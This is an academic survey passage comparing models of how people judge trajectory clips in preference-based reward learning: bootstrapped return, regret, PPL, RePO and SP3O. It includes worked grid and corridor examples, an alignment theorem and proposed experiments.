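Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus an estimate of the reward still to come:

f(σ) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}) + V(s_n)

V is the evaluator's own value function and need not be accurate. In an appendix, Knox and colleagues had briefly considered the same score with V* in place of V.

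The main example is a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. Suppose that it moves along a row of ten cells, that the treasure in cell 10 gives a reward of 20 and that every step costs 1. The robot starts in cell 2. In clip A it takes one step left to cell 1, and in clip B it takes two steps right to cell 4. Partial return favours A by −1 to −2, whatever the evaluator believes about the row. Bootstrapped return depends on where the evaluator thinks a step left from cell 1 would lead:

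| Belief | V(1) | V(4) | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of preferring A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The left wall is solid | 11 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 0.12 |
| The row wraps round to cell 10 | 19 | 16 | 18 | 14 | 0.98 |

Now suppose the wall is solid but the evaluator believes the row wraps around. To the evaluator, A has no regret and B has a regret of 4. A learner that assumes the regret model and knows about the wall can explain this preference only with a large reward for moving left, so the trained robot pushes against the wall. A learner that fits r̂ and V̂ separately can instead attribute the preference to a high V̂ in cell 1 and keep a reward of −1 per step. It then discards V̂ and plans with r̂ and the true transitions, so the robot walks right.

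Marklund and Van Roy call this disentangling goals from beliefs. They also apply it to chess, where a person who cares only about winning may keep choosing clips in which the opponent loses the queen.

When the evaluator's values are correct and transitions are deterministic, bootstrapped return and regret are closely related. Segment regret is then V*(s₀) minus the partial return and minus V*(s_n), so

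bootstrapped return of σ = V*(s₀) − regret of σ

If two segments start in the same state, V*(s₀) cancels and the two models predict the same probabilities. Comparisons of such segments therefore can't show which model people follow.

When segments start in different states, the models can rank them in opposite orders. In the corridor without a far wall, suppose one clip shows an agent walking from 10 cells away from the goal to 8, and another shows it walking from 3 cells away to 5. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time. The bootstrapped returns are −10 and −7, so the model based on them predicts that people will prefer the second clip 95 per cent of the time, because that agent still ends closer to the goal.

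### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy justify their score with two axioms about a person who has preferences both between segments and between lotteries, which are probability distributions over infinite trajectories. A policy and a start state together produce a lottery.

1. Some reward function r(s, a) expresses the person's preferences between lotteries. They prefer the lottery with the higher expected discounted return as γ approaches 1. In effect, the higher average reward per step wins, and any extra reward collected along the way breaks ties.
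2. The person imagines that some policy π and transitions P, either of which may be wrong, will generate whatever follows a segment. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with it and continues under π and P. The share of time that this imagined process spends in each state in the long run must not depend on where it starts.

According to the alignment theorem, under these axioms, the bootstrapped returns of some pair (r, V) reproduce all the person's preferences between segments. In every such pair, r expresses the person's preferences between lotteries, so a learner that finds any such pair has a suitable reward function.

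To see why such a pair exists, let r̄ be the average reward per step in the imagined process. By the second axiom, r̄ is the same after every segment. If we subtract r̄ from each reward, the rewards after the segment have a finite expected total, V(s_n), that depends only on the last state. Comparing two imagined futures then means comparing their bootstrapped returns, each of which is the sum of r − r̄ within the segment plus V(s_n). The person's beliefs affect the reward only through the constant r̄, and in an endless task a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies. If the task has a terminal state, the learner has to treat it as one more state with its own reward, so that the constant applies there too.

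The claim about every fitting pair requires comparisons between segments of all lengths. Error-free comparisons between single outcomes can't show whether a gamble that gives a reward of 11 or −10 is worth taking. But people could compare a long segment in which the agent gambles many times and wins half the time with an equally long segment of safe steps. Marklund and Van Roy point out that a mixture over time can thus replace a mixture by chance. The theorem assumes that people can judge any sequence of states and actions, including sequences that the environment would never produce, such as repeated gambles in the risky choice, where the episode ends after one gamble.

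People who judge clips by partial return have V = 0 in every state. This can violate the second axiom, because anyone who looked ahead would value states with different futures differently. Marklund and Van Roy cover this case by adding a fictitious state without rewards, which the person imagines the agent enters when the clip ends.

### What short clips can't show

The learner has to divide each score between r̂ and V̂, and one-step clips don't contain enough information to do this in a deterministic task. Suppose action a leads from s to s'. For any function g of the state, let

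r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + g(s')

V̂(s') = V(s') − g(s')

r̂ and V̂ have the same sum as r and V, so they fit every one-step comparison equally well. Setting g = V makes V̂ zero and puts all anticipated reward into r̂. If g is instead 3 for the cell two steps from the goal in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, the learned reward contains the simple bonus from the discussion of shaping, which made the agent step in and out of that cell forever.

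Two-step clips can reveal the error. V̂ subtracts g only at the last state, so g(s₁) remains in the score, and comparing clips that pass through different middle states shows whether g varies between those states. Random transitions can help even with single-step clips, if the reward depends only on the state and action. When the same action in the same state leads to two different next states, r̂(s, a) is the same for both, so any difference in people's preferences must come from V.

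Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated evaluators on a 5 × 5 grid. Both wanted the robot to go to the top right corner and stay there. One knew the walls were solid, but the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and therefore overvalued the other corners. The evaluators compared random paths of length 3 that ended in different states, and their choices included logistic noise. The method recovered the shared reward from either evaluator's answers, and the learned reward had a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons.

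This is a lot of data for a task with only 25 rewards and 25 values to learn. Multiplying the evaluator's values by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning further. Comparing only paths that end in the same state sped learning up, because V(s_n) then cancels. Bootstrapped return and partial return make the same predictions in these comparisons, so leaving V out of the learner's model causes no error.

Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens when a learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether unlimited suitable data lead to a reward that fits the person's goals. Its entries for people who judge by regret apply when the agent knows the true transitions.

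| People judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return works well for people who judge by partial return because a learner can set V̂ to 0. Setting V̂ to 0 doesn't help if people judge by regret and hold mistaken beliefs, because every step's score then depends on those beliefs.

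Assuming that preferences reflect regret can lead to a bad policy if they actually reflect partial return. For example, suppose that in a good state, staying gives a reward slightly below 0 and moving to a bad state gives 0. Every action in the bad state gives −1. People who judge single steps by partial return slightly prefer moving to staying. A learner that assumes this preference reflects regret infers that moving is optimal, so its agent leaves the good state.

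If people judge clips by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes partial return, the learned reward depends on which pairs of clips people see. Suppose action a has a reward of 0 and action b has a reward of 0.5, but the clip of a ends in a state with a value of 1 and the clip of b ends in a state with a value of −1. Adding reward and end-state value gives scores of 1 for a and −0.5 for b. If this pair appears often enough, the learned reward will be higher for a than for b.

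### Anticipated reward read as reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) is about the same mistake. In its introductory example, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if Alice likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health. A learner that attributes her choice entirely to reward can't tell these cases apart.

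It might seem harmless to reward an agent for reaching states that people value, since this leads it along the route that they would take. Marklund and colleagues show that it can instead produce the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The instrumental goal comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
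- The terminal goal has a large reward M. Despite its name it doesn't end the task, and the agent returns from it to the common state.

The agent should maximise its average reward per step. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal gives −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

V* counts the expected reward above this average. The instrumental goal is worth 18.6 more than the common state because the large reward is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward conflates reward and value if, apart from a constant and a positive scale factor,

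r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some β above 0 and at most 1. With β = 0.07, the learned reward at the instrumental goal is 0.37 higher than in the common state. An agent that stays there gets 0.37 per step, whereas one that completes full rounds gets 0.20. So a 7 per cent share of value in the learned reward is enough to make the agent stop just short of the terminal goal and lose 1 at every step. For any fixed β, however small, the same thing happens once M is large enough and ε small enough.

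Ordinary reward learning can produce the extreme case, β = 1. Suppose people judge by bootstrapped return and compare two single transitions from the same state. The reward of the shared first state cancels, so their preference depends only on the values of the two states that follow. A learner that assumes partial return and gives each state one reward then recovers V plus a constant, if the comparisons link all the states. In the example with ε = 0.01, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer segments, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value.

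This result depends on the learned function taking only the state as input. If it could also depend on the action, the agent might learn advantages, which don't cause the problem here because staying at the instrumental goal has an A* of −1.19 and moving on has 0. Potential-based shaping also avoids the problem because it subtracts V(s) when the agent leaves a state, whereas a reward that includes V(s) adds it again at every step the agent stays.

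Marklund and colleagues expect problems when the agent can't often visit some states with high reward but can often visit other states with low reward and high value. They have proved the result only for the three-state example, and they doubt that a learned reward will be an exact mixture of r and V* in practice. But there is some evidence that people's anticipation of later rewards affects learned rewards. Marklund and Van Roy cite experiments in which Christiano and colleagues fitted rewards under the partial-return model and the results reflected those expectations.

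### The policy that acted

The values in a clip's score could also depend on which agent is acting. Suppose an agent can take a wide path worth 8, or a narrow path worth 10 if it makes the right move at the end and 0 if it doesn't. The narrow path is better for an optimal agent, but an agent that makes the last move at random would average 5 on it and do better on the wide path.

Cho and colleagues designed Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL) to learn from people who take the agent's ability into account. It uses the regret V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), which depends on the behaviour policy μ. In the example, a random agent has a regret of 10 − 5 = 5 for the narrow path and 10 − 8 = 2 for the wide one, so people would prefer the wide path 95 per cent of the time. Under the ordinary regret model, the regret is 0 for the narrow path and 2 for the wide one, whichever agent acts, so people would prefer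 the narrow path 88 per cent of the time.

If a dataset mixes clips from skilled and unskilled agents, people's preferences between them seem to contradict each other. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour after every clip may attribute the contradictions to chance in the environment and learn the wrong policy. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch. They address it by labelling each clip with the policy that produced it.

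The method uses soft values with an entropy bonus, which allow us to write the regret in terms of policies alone:

1. The derivation of the soft optimal policy showed that a policy μ loses α times its KL divergence from π* in each state where it acts.
2. Adding up these losses over the states that follow a step, with a discount, gives the difference between Q* and Q^μ:

Q*(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a) = α E_μ( γ KL₁ + γ² KL₂ + … )

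Here KL_l is the divergence of μ from π* in the state l steps later.

3. Since Q* − V* is α log π*(a|s), the score of a step is

Q^μ(s, a) − V*(s) = α log π*(a|s) − α E_μ( γ KL₁ + γ² KL₂ + … )

The first term is the score that CPL uses. The second lowers a step's score if the agent is likely to act badly afterwards. For example, suppose the step leads to the earlier choice between actions worth −1 and −3, with α = 1. A policy that chooses at random diverges from the optimal one by 0.43, so without discounting the step's score is 0.43 lower.

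The extra term pulls the learned policy towards the policies that produced preferred segments and pushes it away from those that produced rejected ones. Computing this term exactly would require new runs from every step of every segment. Cho and colleagues therefore treat the rest of each recorded segment as a single run, and average over a fixed number of later steps. With zero later steps, the method reduces to CPL.

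It is odd as a description of how people judge longer clips. Each step's score includes the mistakes that the agent was likely to make afterwards, even if the clip shows that it didn't make them. For example, if the random agent in the three-cell corridor happens to walk straight from the third cell to the first, its steps have regrets of 8 and 5, ignoring the entropy bonus. The 8 includes an expected loss from wandering in the second cell, which the viewer can see didn't happen.

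Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the six robot-arm tasks that had been used to test CPL. They used the original recordings and a second set that mixed in agents with a success rate of only 20 per cent. Each set had either one comparison per segment or comparisons between all segments, which gave 24 combinations of task and dataset. PPL had a higher success rate than CPL in 22 of them. It was the best method overall in 14, and a two-stage method that first learns a reward function was best in nine of the others. In the bin-picking task with mixed agents and few comparisons, the success rates were 84 per cent for PPL, 48 for the two-stage method and 18 for CPL. In the door-opening task, they were 34 per cent for PPL, 44 for the two-stage method and 19 for CPL.

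The policy labels seem to help when agents differ. When Cho and colleagues instead assumed that each agent was certain to take the actions it took, performance fell slightly on the recordings of similar agents and substantially on the mixed ones. But the preferences came from one fully trained agent's value estimates, which should be close to optimal values whichever agent produced the clip, so the simulated evaluators probably took little account of that agent's ability. If so, part of PPL's success may come from its extra term keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour.

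### A version for language models

Kim and colleagues adapted the method to language models as Regret-based Preference Optimization, or RePO. The actions are parts of a response. The score of part o_t of a response with T parts is approximately

α ( log( π(o_t)/π_ref(o_t) ) + average over later parts of log( π(o)/μ(o) ) )

where each probability is conditional on the text so far. The first term is the one in DPO. The second requires the probabilities that the model which wrote the response gave to each part. If these aren't available, a simpler version sets μ(o) to 1.

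The table compares both versions with DPO and KTO on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, scored by percentage correct. Arena-Hard is a set of general requests, scored by the percentage of comparisons won.

| Test | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO with μ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, smaller model | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| GSM8K, larger model | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
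| MATH, smaller model | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| MATH, larger model | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 65.7 |
| Arena-Hard, smaller model | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| Arena-Hard, larger model | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |

RePO does better than DPO throughout, but the size of its lead is uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, DPO scores 63.7 on MATH with the larger model instead of 56.7, which would reduce the lead from 9 points to 2. KTO, which doesn't use the behaviour policy, beats the full version of RePO on all five mathematics tests with the larger model.

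The simpler version also did better than the full one in seven of the ten mathematics comparisons, so knowing the true behaviour policy doesn't explain the gains there. One reason may be that a single model wrote all the solutions in the mathematics data, so there was no mixture of policies to distinguish.

Kim and colleagues also argue that RePO inherently favors finished solutions, since an unfinished one may still go wrong. To test this, they cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added pairs in which the complete solution was preferred. With 30,000 such pairs, the smaller model's GSM8K score rose from 72.6 to 77.7 under DPO but stayed at about 80 under RePO. This is consistent with the argument, although RePO also had less room to improve.

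### The value of the current policy

*SP3O* drops the comparison with optimal behaviour. For a segment of L state-action pairs, it assumes the score

f(σ) = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^{L−2} r_{L−1} + γ^{L−1} Q̂(s_L, a_L)

Q̂ is the evaluator's estimate, with an error of at most ν, of Q^π for the policy π that produced the clip. According to the paper, someone who watches an agent can get an idea of how it will continue to behave without knowing the best policy.

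The method trains a policy without a reward model. It collects several answers about each pair of segments and inverts the logistic formula to estimate the difference between their scores. It then makes the actions in higher-scoring segments more likely. When the segments come from the current policy and the evaluator's estimates are exact, the expected direction of improvement is the same as for the full task.

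Suppose the evaluator can watch N steps in total and every reward lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) √( L log(2/δ) / N ) + γ^{L−1} ν

Longer segments reduce the effect of the evaluator's mistakes. With γ = 0.99, the second term falls from 0.96ν for L = 5 to 0.61ν for L = 50. But the evaluator then sees fewer segments, and the first term roughly triples. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best segment length rose with the number of steps the evaluator could watch, as the formula predicts.

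On three simulated robots, the method did better than competing methods at the longest time horizon with at least one of the three segment lengths tested. However, the simulated evaluators based Q̂ on the rewards that the agent later collected in the recording, while people would have to guess those rewards from the clip. The simulated evaluators also gave 50 answers per pair. In a second experiment, on reducing toxic language, a classifier compared individual sentences and didn't estimate future reward.

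### Telling the models apart

None of these experiments shows which values people use, because programs supplied the preferences. The models do make different demands on an evaluator:

| Model | Score of a segment | What the evaluator has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | Sum of r | The rewards in the clip |
| Regret | Sum of Q* − V* | How the environment works and the best behaviour in it |
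| Bootstrapped return | Sum of r, plus V of the last state | The rewards in the clip; beliefs about the future may be wrong |
| PPL and RePO | Sum of Q^μ − V* | The best behaviour, and how the agent in the clip would carry on |
| SP3O | Sum of r before the last step, plus Q^π of the last step | The rewards in the clip, and how the agent in it would carry on |

They also predict different answers from people, which suggests several experiments.

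Three of the models make different predictions about the two corridor clips described above, in which one agent moves from 10 cells away from the goal to 8 and the other moves from 3 to 5. Partial return predicts an even split. Regret predicts a strong preference for the first agent, which makes no mistakes, while bootstrapped return with correct values predicts a strong preference for the second, which ends closer to the goal.

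**Different beliefs.** Researchers could show the same clips to two groups and tell only one group that the row of cells wraps round. If people judge by partial return, the groups will give the same answers. If the answers differ, researchers can fit r̂ and V̂ to each group separately, using clips of several lengths. If people judge by bootstrapped return, the two groups should have the same r̂ apart from a constant. If people judge by regret, their beliefs will affect r̂ as well.

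An experiment could show everyone the same two clips, one of an agent choosing the narrow path and one of it choosing the wide path, and tell half the people that the agent is an expert and the other half that it acts at random. The regret model predicts that what people are told will not change their preferences. PPL and SP3O predict that 88 per cent of the first group will prefer the narrow path, but only 5 per cent of the second. Bootstrapped return can fit either result if V can depend on the agent.

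If two clips show the same gamble, one won and one lost, the regret model and PPL predict an even split, while partial return and bootstrapped return predict that people will prefer the win. SP3O also predicts a preference for the win if the clip continues for a step after the result, because its score excludes luck only in the last step.

Bootstrapped return always fits the training data at least as well as partial return does, because the learner can choose V̂ freely and setting V̂ = 0 gives the partial-return model. A fair comparison of the two models therefore has to use answers that the researchers kept out of training.
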